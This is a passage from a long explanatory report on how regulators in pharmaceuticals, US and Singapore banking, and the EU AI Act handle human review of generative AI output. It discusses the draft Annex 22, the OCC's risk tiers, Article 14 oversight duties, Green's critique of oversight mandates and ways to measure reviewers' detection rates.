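| The system flags uncertain results | The model can assign a high probability to false text | Measure how well the flags predict errors |
| The manufacturer controls changes | The provider may change the model | Run a fixed version on the company's own computers |

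Drapeau is too pessimistic in calling the independence of test data unprovable. The draft suggests collecting test data after training has finished, and a manufacturer could do that with its own new deviation reports. Some of these would still resemble older documents in the training data, but the company could at least rule out that the training data included the reports themselves.

Running a fixed version also weakens the objection that language models are probabilistic. A company that controls the model and the computers can remove most of the random variation in its output. This makes the system easier to test but doesn't make it accurate, since the model could give the same wrong answer every time. The third problem is the hardest, because a reviewer who gets no reliable warning has to check every output for errors.

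The industry mainly wants regulators to judge each use by its risks. ISPE asked them to permit generative AI, language models and other probabilistic models in critical applications if companies evaluate them rigorously and justify their use. It argued that limiting critical uses to static models would restrict innovation. Many others also opposed banning whole categories of technology, which GMP Publishing, a specialist publisher, describes as one of the most significant themes of the consultation.

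Drapeau adds that drug manufacturing already depends on a highly variable component, people. Two qualified employees may reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and the same employee may do so on different days. Manufacturers manage this variation through training, procedures and monitoring. A post on the ISPE blog takes a similar approach to AI, proposing that companies validate the surrounding computer system in the traditional way and measure the quality of the model's output separately. Without that measurement, a company could have secure, traceable records of answers that nobody had shown to be correct.

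The comparison with people is a persuasive argument against a rule based on variability alone, but employees usually make different mistakes, while one model may make the same mistake at every site that uses it. The rating error at the packaging site, for example, affected its deviations for months. People can also fail in similar ways, but a company that replaces many separate judgements with one model needs to check more carefully for repeated errors.

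A risk-based rule would be better if companies could show that their controls catch enough errors, because it would allow useful systems and exclude unreliable ones based on evidence. If they can't, such a rule may mean trusting a reviewer whose detection rate nobody knows. The exclusion avoids that danger but also keeps out systems that might make fewer mistakes than the people now doing the work.

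### The 2026 workshop and the status of the draft

Regulators received about 1,300 comments on the draft, according to notes from a February 2026 meeting (EMA, 2026). At that meeting, industry associations repeated their request for a more flexible rule, and the regulators replied that they had no position on it yet. In May, Cuddy, who chairs EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, said the drafters would consider whether the text could focus on a model's impact and ways to reduce its risks, instead of on whether the model is deterministic (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*).

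EMA then held a two-day workshop. Experts presented their views in an open session on 30 June 2026, and the drafting group reviewed them privately on 1 July. The event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions EMA put to the experts. Many concern guardrails, which are technical measures to prevent, detect or contain bad output. EMA asked what evidence would show that guardrails work, and how much human oversight companies would still need with guardrails in place. It also asked whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI regardless of the guardrails and oversight.

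These are the right questions, but the answers came largely from organisations with an interest in the outcome. In EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers from the pharmaceutical federation EFPIA lead three of the six topics, including human oversight, and speakers from ISPE and the Parenteral Drug Association, another industry body, lead the other three. EMA also invited academics and regulators, and said it expected the workshop to produce a report.

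The workshop did not change the published text. In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, put publication in early 2027. According to Drapeau, the inspectors' work plan still aimed to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. On 4 November, Bhandari wrote that Annex 22 was still a consultation draft and that its wording might change. At a 2025 conference, summarised in Potter's *Shaping Tomorrow's Pharmaceutical Framework*, Cuddy accepted that the annex would probably need updating relatively quickly.

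## Banks: supervisors decide what to ask of human review

The European draft for drug manufacturers would keep generative AI out of critical decisions. Bank supervisors in the United States and Singapore let banks use it even in lending, but they look for stronger controls, including human review, where a mistake would do more harm. Banks also have an older method for checking whether a model works, which supervisors developed for models that produce numbers.

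### How a bank checks a credit score

Model risk management is the practice of finding out how a model could be wrong and limiting the damage if it is. The main American text on it is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued jointly in April 2026. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A typical example is a credit-scoring model, which uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the chance that the applicant will fail to repay.

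Banks normally validate a model before they first use it, gathering evidence of how reliable it is and where its limits are. Validators examine the model's design, including its data and assumptions, and compare its estimates with what actually happened, which is called outcomes analysis. For example, if a score gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, about 300 should default. If 450 do, the score was too optimistic or economic conditions have changed, and either way the bank has reason to adjust the model. The bank keeps monitoring the model in the same way after launch.

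The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts throughout the model's life. These experts need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. An analyst who works for the model's developer may see a problem but be unable to stop the launch.

None of this requires a person to check every score. Doing so would not help much, because a borrower given a 3% chance of default can default even if the score was right. The bank can judge the model only from its results over many borrowers.

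Letters that tell applicants why the bank refused them a loan are different, because each letter is right or wrong by itself and no later event shows which. An applicant who receives the wrong reason may accept it. The table compares the checks for the two kinds of output.

| Check | Credit score | AI-drafted letter |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Experts examine the variables and assumptions | A language model has no short list of variables to examine |
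| Outcomes | The bank compares predicted and actual defaults | Someone has to compare letters with the files |
| Monitoring | New repayment data arrive as loans run | Someone has to repeat the comparison |

The bank can still calculate an error rate for letters, but experts have to compare a sample of them with their files. If each comparison takes 15 minutes, a sample of 1,000 letters takes 250 hours. The result may also go out of date quickly. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, American supervisors recognise that conventional validation may be insufficient for systems that change often, give varying answers or rely on another company's model.

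Outcomes analysis, which is part of the older method, would transfer well to human review. According to the guidance, when a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, this analysis helps to evaluate that judgement. Human review relies on expert judgement too, so a bank could compare its reviewers' decisions with answers it already knows to be right, just as it compares credit scores with defaults.

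### The guidance of April 2026 leaves out generative AI

The Federal Reserve's version of the guidance is SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, which had set out the principles of model risk management since 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13.

The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions such as sending messages or moving money) because, they said, these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". A footnote leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them using their general risk management practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the agencies planned to ask for public information on banks' use of AI, including these two kinds.

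So a bank that scored an applicant with a traditional model and wrote the refusal letter with a language model had detailed guidance on the scoring model and almost none on the language model. The exclusion had limited practical effect, because the guidance is not enforceable and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But it left unclear what an examiner would look for in the bank's use of the language model.

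### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC answered part of that question by issuing a bulletin titled *Super Intelligence* (2026) and a framework for its examiners. The OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, together with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". An executive order introduced the term that autumn. It does not mean machines more intelligent than people, and it would cover a chatbot that answers employees' questions about holiday leave.

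The OCC discloses in a footnote that it prepared the framework itself with the help of AI and that the content has been "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". The footnote states this control but does not explain what the reviewer compared the text with or how many errors they found.

The OCC groups 16 components into six pillars. The table summarises the pillars and adds an example of each for a tool that drafts refusal letters.

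| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It may draft letters but not send them |
| Risk | What follows if its output is unfit for use | An applicant receives the wrong reason |
| Control | What prevents harmful actions | An employee approves each letter |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named manager receives error figures |
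| Resilience | How the bank contains and repairs failures | The bank can find every affected applicant |
| Assurance | What shows that controls still work | Someone tests how many wrong letters employees catch |

Under the purpose pillar, examiners may treat activity outside a system's approved purpose as a control failure even when the output looks reasonable, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains. Reviewers of individual letters would easily miss such activity. If the letter tool starts answering questions about early repayment, a reviewer might find the answers correct and approve them, even though the bank never tested the tool for that work and has no estimate of its error rate.

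The OCC judges risk by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has transferred to the system and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. This is sensible, because losing money harms a customer just as much whether the program was simple or complex. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

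### What the framework asks about reviewers

The OCC's framework covers human-in-the-loop approval and human-on-the-loop monitoring, and describes a monitor as someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. The right amount of human involvement depends on the possible consequences, the system's autonomy and whether the bank can reverse the action. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) also lists the volume of work as a factor.

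A reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or change an output. These requirements resemble Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. The OCC warns against reducing the reviewer's role to "a nominal click". The law firm Greenberg Traurig adds in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) that high-volume approvals may undermine oversight. An employee who must approve 400 letters in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each, which leaves little time to consult the applicant's file.

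Monitoring has a similar limit. Suppose an AI agent sends customers 20 messages a minute and a human monitor needs five minutes to notice a mistake and stop it. The agent will have sent 100 messages by then. If the bank limits the agent to two messages a minute, it will have sent only ten. Rate limits therefore make a human monitor more useful even if the monitor reacts no faster. The framework includes them among its safeguards, along with circuit breakers that halt a system automatically.

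The framework also covers what happens after an error reaches customers. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independently verify that it has put things right. An error caught in review should lead to a similar search. If an employee notices that a letter states the wrong fee, other customers may already have received letters with the same mistake, and correcting only the new letter doesn't help them.

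### What examiners can do about weak review

The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, so it sets no minimum detection rate and a bank cannot fail to comply with it. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves.

However, existing law still applies. A bank that misstates a fee may break consumer protection law whether an employee or a language model wrote the statement.

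The distinction affects when an examiner can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to address. Crowell & Moring explain that, under standards in force since 2 November 2026, the OCC needs an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. A possible future violation is not enough. If employees approve refusal letters without reading them, an examiner can raise the concern informally, but unless the practice meets the financial criteria, a formal finding may have to wait until wrong letters have reached customers.

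This gives banks little reason to measure how well their reviewers perform just to satisfy the OCC. But a bank that describes a use as low-risk because a person checks the output may have to show that the checking works, and approval records alone would be weak evidence.

### Where a summary and a refusal letter belong

The OCC gives four illustrative risk tiers. Examiners can consider seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the impact on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance (for example, whether the model comes from an outside supplier). The OCC does not prescribe a scoring formula or a fixed set of controls for each tier.

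| Tier | Typical features | Some of the OCC's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly, hard to reverse, high impact, at least partly autonomous | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in decisions, while a person monitors | AI-assisted assessment of loan applications, customer messages initiated by an agent |
| 3, moderate | Supports decisions, a person must approve, reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
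| 4, low | No customer or financial data, no direct action | General questions from employees, code assistance |

The same product can belong in two tiers, depending on what the bank lets it do. Code assistance, for example, is generally in tier 4, but it is in tier 2 when it changes internal code or access to data.

An internal summary for a credit memo, the document in which staff set out the case for or against a loan, belongs in tier 3. The loan officer can compare the summary with the original documents and correct it before anyone lends money. But an error is reversible only until someone relies on the summary. If the summary omits that a company broke the terms of an earlier loan, the officer may recommend lending, and the bank cannot easily get the money back. A reviewer of these summaries therefore has to look for omissions as well as false statements.

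The OCC's examples do not include a letter refusing credit, so the letter's tier depends on how the bank produces it. If the AI makes the credit decision in real time and sends the letter, the use belongs in tier 1. If an employee makes the decision and an AI agent sends the explanation while someone monitors, the use belongs in tier 2 because the explanation is a customer message initiated by an agent.

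A system in which an employee approves each drafted letter is harder to classify. Mandatory approval is a feature of tier 3, but the letter contains a customer's financial data and explains a decision that may stop them from buying a home, so tier 2 is the safer choice. The explainability factor also supports tier 2, because it includes whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice, the document that tells an applicant why a lender turned them down. A draft might give low income as the reason when the bank refused the loan because of a short credit history. Both reasons would sound plausible, so the reviewer needs the record of the decision as well as the applicant's file.

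This classification is partly circular, because the tier helps determine how much human review a use needs and the presence of human review helps determine the tier. Suppose 200 of 10,000 refusal letters give the wrong reason. Reviewers who catch 90% of these errors let 20 through, while reviewers who catch 10% let 180 through. A bank that considered only whether an employee approves each letter would put both arrangements in the same tier. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) warns that merely designating a reviewer may not provide meaningful oversight.

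A bank can avoid this circular reasoning by first classifying the use as if nobody reviewed the output, then moving it to a lower risk tier only if tests show that reviewers catch enough of the errors. This takes more work than recording that a human is in the loop, but it prevents an untested control from lowering the estimated risk.

Banks that set tiers by consequ ​ence can also underestimate small errors that recur. Overstating a fee by $5 in one letter does little harm, but the same mistake in 200,000 letters costs customers $1 million if they all pay. A reviewer who sees one letter at a time might reasonably treat the error as minor, so the bank needs to consider how many outputs could share an error as well as how serious each one could be.

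### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. They set out what MAS expects of the institutions themselves, unlike the OCC's framework.

Those expectations depend on how the AI is used. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential information, are enough when poor performance is unlikely to materially harm the institution, its customers or others. These uses include drafting and proofreading emails, summarising internal meeting notes and designing marketing materials. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting require closer scrutiny and stronger controls.

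With this threshold, banks don't have to build a review process for every meeting summary. But the type of document is an unreliable guide to impact. An email that arranges a meeting can do little harm, while one that tells a customer what it costs to repay a loan early could cause a loss. Basic policies may be enough for a summary of meeting notes, but a summary that a loan officer will rely on probably needs more. A bank should apply the test of material impact to each use and treat the examples as illustrations.

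Institutions must keep an inventory of their AI uses, including the approved uses, the training data and the people accountable. They must also assess the risks, including the system's autonomy and the consequences of poor performance. They then apply controls in proportion to the risk, including testing, human oversight, monitoring and change management.

The guidelines' expectations on governance, inventories and risk assessments apply from 7 October 2027. Banks have until 7 October 2028 to meet those on testing, monitoring and human oversight, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (The Straits Times gives 8 October). This order makes sense because a bank cannot test systems that it doesn't know it has, but a bank could have a complete inventory for a year before it has to meet the expectations on human oversight.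 MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agentic AI.

The version that MAS put out for consultation in November 2025 said that human oversight should take account of reviewers' automation bias and decision fatigue, and that institutions should document interventions, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*. It is unclear whether the final version keeps this wording. The Straits Times and The Business Times both list human oversight among the final expectations, but neither mentions automation bias or reviewer fatigue. If MAS dropped the wording, a bank could more easily argue that assigning a reviewer was enough.

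The consultation version also separated inherent risk, which exists before any controls, from residual risk, which remains after them. A bank needs this distinction to avoid the circular classification described above. But without evidence of how much human review and other controls reduce the risk, the bank can only guess at the residual risk.

An industry handbook, the *AI Risk Management Operationalisation Handbook*, accompanies the guidelines. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, a law firm network, a spreadsheet that comes with it describes guardrails for generative AI, where to apply each one and which specific controls a bank could adopt. The material includes two case studies, one on extracting and summarising information from documents and one on generating code. A bank with a summarisation tool can start from the controls in the first, but it still has to test how well they work on its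 own documents. Singapore has also run a pilot in which outside testers examined 17 working AI applications.

### Accountability for the whole process

Some regulators consider human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, a May 2026 article on the trade site Risk.net, reports this view from officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system. They say institutions should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as they did before introducing the technology.

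For refusal letters, this means that a manager who was responsible when employees wrote them would remain responsible when a language model writes them. A reviewer can reject a letter with the wrong fee, but only the manager can have the system take every fee from the bank's own database, so that the model never writes one. This lowers the error rate in the formula for escaped errors before review begins. The manager can also hire more reviewers or decide that a tool isn't good enough to use.

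Looking at the whole process can reveal problems that can't be seen in any single letter. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two districts where applicants have similar finances, and refuses 12% in one and 20% in the other. Each refusal might come with a plausible reason, so a reviewer reading them one at a time could approve every refusal and miss a difference between the districts that needs an explanation. MAS wants institutions to pay particular attention to this kind of unfair denial in credit and insurance.

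The officials are therefore right that reviewing outputs is not enough, but it is less clear that accountability can fill the gap. Accountability gives someone a motive to find errors but doesn't give them a way to do it. Lawyers are personally responsible for what they file, and hundreds have still submitted invented citations. If a bank makes a manager accountable for its refusal letters and changes nothing else, the model makes as many mistakes as before and the reviewers catch the same share.

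The manager may not learn that there is a problem. In the earlier example of 10,000 letters, when the detection rate fell from 60% to 30%, the number of errors that reviewers missed rose from 80 to 140. If one recipient in ten complains, the manager hears of 14 wrong letters instead of eight. The manager could easily attribute the six extra complaints to chance, although 60 more people have received a wrong letter.

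An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, proposes testing accountability by asking whether a bank could immediately name the person responsible for the ongoing performance of each AI agent in its critical processes. Many banks might struggle to do so. But even if a bank can name that manager, the manager may not know how often the agent is wrong or how many of its mistakes the reviewers catch. An examiner would learn more by asking the manager for those two figures and how the bank obtained them.

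A manager may also prefer not to know the reviewers' detection rate, because measuring it costs money and a poor result creates a record that the manager knew about the weakness. One remedy is effective challenge, an idea from model risk management. A bank could have someone outside the manager's team test the reviewers, and give that person enough standing to delay a launch or require changes. The April guidance does not apply this idea to generative AI, but according to Morrison Foerster, some principles of model risk management may be instructive for generative AI under the OCC's framework.

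Even a well-informed manager cannot always replace the review of individual letters. The manager may learn from monthly figures that 0.5% of refusals gave the wrong reason, and can then fix the cause. By then, an applicant who might have corrected a mistake in their credit record may already have lost the house they wanted to buy. Where a single error can do that much harm, someone or something has to catch it before the letter goes out.

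## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

The OCC treats mandatory human approval as a typical feature of moderate-risk uses, so adding a reviewer can help move a system into a lower risk tier. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, mostly rules this out. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements, including human oversight, for those it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, which adding a human reviewer does not change.

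### Which generative uses are high-risk

The provider is usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment, or because the provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

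The same language model can be subject to the duty in one use but not in another. The table applies the list to some common uses, though the answers for the judge, the lawyer and the refusal letter are inferences from the list.

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is a listed use |
| Judging whether a person can repay a loan | Yes | Creditworthiness of individuals is a listed use |
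| Judging a company's credit from its accounts | No | The listed use covers only individuals |
| Wording a refusal letter after an employee has decided | Probably not | The tool does not assess the applicant |
| Helping a judge research the law | Probably | Assisting judicial authorities is a listed use |
| Helping a lawyer draft a brief | Probably not | A lawyer is not a judicial authority |
| Writing marketing copy | No | No listed use applies |

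A provider can claim an exemption for a listed use that poses no significant risk. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* gives the four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without influencing the human assessment, or does preparatory work. No ground applies if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically processes their data to evaluate things such as their performance at work.

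Suppose an employer receives 400 job applications. A language model summarises each one and scores it out of 100. A recruiter then reads the 40 highest-scoring applications and decides whom to interview. This tool is high-risk even though a person makes the decision. The provider could not call it preparatory because a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation does not qualify, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains. Scoring applicants is probably also profiling.

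Moving the scores to a separate program would not help to secure an exemption, since the draft guidelines treat programs that jointly influence a decision as one system. A tool that only summarised applications would be more borderline, because a summary can still affect who gets an interview. One that only converted applications to a single file format would have a much better claim.

The employer might instead paste the applications into a general-purpose chatbot. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) warns that using such a tool for a high-risk purpose can make the user a provider. A single recruiter's prompt could therefore make the employer responsible for the system's design as well as its use.

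Suppose a clothing shop uses the same model to draft 400 product descriptions. Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight, does not apply, even if nobody reads the drafts. If a description wrongly calls a jacket waterproof, customers have to rely on consumer law. But Article 14 could apply if the shop used the tool to choose who sees its job adverts, because the recruitment category includes targeted job advertising, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

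The classification is a poor guide to whether a deployer needs a good review step. For example, drafting a drug manufacturer's master production record falls outside all eight areas, although an error in the record could affect many batches.

### What the provider has to build in

The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current wording of the oversight rule. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

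For the ranking tool, the provider could display each summary beside the original application. It could also instruct employers to read a random sample of the applications with low scores. Suppose the tool wrongly gives low scores to 18 good applicants, whose applications all end up among the 360 that nobody reads. A recruiter who checks the top 40 perfectly will catch none of these errors, but a random sample of 40 from the rest would include two of the 18 on average.

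Article 14 also lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example for the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | The recruiter knows that it often misreads career breaks |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training includes strong applicants whom the tool scored badly |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score measures similarity to the job advert |
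| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The recruiter can interview the applicant ranked 200th |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | The recruiter can halt the ranking and read the applications instead |

These abilities cover much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access, but the list does not include having enough time to use them. A recruiter with 30 seconds for each application could have all five abilities in principle and still be unable to compare a summary with a four-page CV. Article 14 also sets no minimum detection rate.

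### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it.

A second check lets fewer false matches through, though it helps less if the same resemblance misleads both people or if the second person knows the first one's decision. Requiring two confirmations also rejects more correct matches. If each person independently rejects 10% of correct matches, the two-person check will reject 19%.

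The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where two checks are considered disproportionate under EU or national law. In those areas a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### What the deployer has to do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. Article 26 does not define "support", which could include enough time to check the output.

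A deployer must also:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system operates;
- suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if there is reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk;
- keep the logs it generates for at least six months, if the deployer controls them; and
- tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them.

Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Banks can meet the general monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial services law.

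These duties would help prevent some of the failures in earlier cases. Purolea had nobody who knew the manufacturing rules well enough to notice what its AI agent had left out, and a deployer in that position would struggle to show that it had assigned a competent overseer. The logs would help less, because they may show only that a recruiter approved a ranking.

### Dates, standards and guidance

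No organisation has to comply with Article 14 yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The 2027 date applies to the recruitment tool.

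The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

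The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it in English as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) in August, and the public could comment until 7 October. The draft has clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overload, and on how to override or reverse an output. For biometric identification, it also covers the reviewers' independence and competence.

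The draft standard has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. The testing clause could be the most useful part of the standard if it requires a minimum detection rate, because providers would then have to find out whether oversight works. A provider could fail the test and still comply if the clause only requires a record that someone ran it.

The Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 help providers decide whether a system is high-risk, but do not explain how to oversee it. They are not binding, although Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that authorities will use them as a benchmark. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026) reports that the final version is due by the end of 2026. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a non-binding guide to Article 14.

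### Green's argument against oversight mandates

The best-known criticism of rules like Article 14 comes from Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents from around the world, including the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. His argument has five steps:

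1. These policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them.
3. Oversight therefore leaves much of the risk in place.
4. Officials and the public nevertheless feel reassured, so they accept algorithms that they should have improved or rejected.
5. When an algorithm causes harm, the blame falls on the overseer instead of on the people who chose and built it.

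Green concludes that oversight mandates legitimise flawed systems.

For the second step, he cites experiments in which people followed wrong advice and overrode correct advice. Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct at three times the actual rate. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. The task itself is also difficult, because governments often adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to judge when its predictions are wrong.

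His example for the fourth step is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the program's errors. It also defended the sentence in that case by saying it would have been the same without the score. Green replies that a score can't improve sentences if it isn't allowed to change any of them.

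He illustrates the fifth step with the wrongful arrest of a man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators made a serious mistake, but they had not chosen the system.

The second step is weaker for some generative uses than for the predictions that Green studied, because a reviewer can look up a citation but not whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. That step applies better to omissions. The fourth step is the hardest to prove. Green shows that courts and agencies cited human oversight when they defended algorithms, but they might have adopted the same algorithms without it.

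Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The experiments would start with members of the public and then move to the staff who would do the overseeing. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

### How well the Act answers him

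Defenders of the Act can reply that human oversight is only one of its safeguards. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14 particularly targets risks that persist despite these requirements. A provider therefore cannot sell an inaccurate system and leave the overseer to make up for it.

This is a good answer to the claim that oversight replaces scrutiny of the system, but it is less convincing if the provider's risk assessment assumes that overseers catch most errors. As with reduced testing under the draft Annex 22, a risk may then look acceptable only because nobody has checked that assumption.

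Another reply is that Article 14 demands more than a person's presence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) compares it with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". A deployer might try to satisfy Article 22 by having someone approve every decision without reading it. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a person who monitors a system and can really intervene may protect people better than one who clicks through each case. Green's objection to rules against "solely" automated decisions therefore does not apply directly to Article 14.

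The third reply is that a provider or deployer can test whether oversight works. Green would agree, since he wants such tests before launch, but he would presume that oversight is ineffective until someone shows otherwise. Article 14, by contrast, requires oversight to be effective but does not explicitly require an experiment with the people who will oversee the system. Green's criticism will apply to the Act if authorities accept a description of the oversight as proof that it works.

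### Can anyone measure compliance?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to assess compliance. An auditor could use a checklist that asks, for example, whether the overseer has received training and whether there is a stop button. This takes little effort, but a system could pass every item while its overseers miss most errors. The auditor could instead have overseers work with the system for a set period and measure whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly.

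Such a test shows much more, but it needs people who know how to run experiments, and the results may not apply to a different workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat it after the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment only where the checklist gives no clear answer. That would save money, but a clear answer on a checklist can be wrong. For the recruitment tool, an auditor could establish in minutes that recruiters are allowed to override a score, but would still not know whether recruiters notice when a score should be overridden.

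Awareness of automation bias is particularly hard to measure. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling this awareness, while the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. The provider controls the screen and the instructions but not the workload, which the deployer sets. A recruiter with 400 applications to process by the evening may accept the system's scores however clearly the screen warns against it.

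Laux and Ruschemeier also see a risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. They argue that the law should instead require measures that make the bias less likely. The trial in Pakistan supports this argument, since wrong advice appears to have misled physicians despite their AI training.

A single decision cannot prove automation bias, because a recruiter who accepts a wrong score may have considered it carefully and still been mistaken. A series of decisions is better evidence, provided the tester also counts how often the recruiter rejects correct output.

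| | Recruiter A | Recruiter B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries flagged (of 10) | 8 | 10 |
| Correct summaries flagged (of 90) | 3 | 60 |

Recruiter B has the higher detection rate but flags two thirds of the correct summaries, which makes the tool nearly useless. A provider that worried only about automation bias might design warnings that make Recruiter A behave like Recruiter B. Laux and Ruschemeier note that such overcorrection can also harm the people affected by the decisions.

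The test works because anyone can compare a summary with the application and see whether a qualification is missing. Testing whether the tool should have ranked an applicant 30th instead of 50th would be much harder, since experienced recruiters might disagree. Langer and colleagues raise the same problem with fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. A provider should still measure the errors that people agree on.

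Even a precise detection rate does not settle whether oversight is effective enough. If recruiters notice 80% of missing qualifications, one affected applicant in five still loses a fair chance at the job. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* observes that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Until a standard sets the acceptance threshold, it has to be chosen by providers and deployers, who pay for any extra checking.

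## Singapore's pilot: outside testers examine 17 working applications

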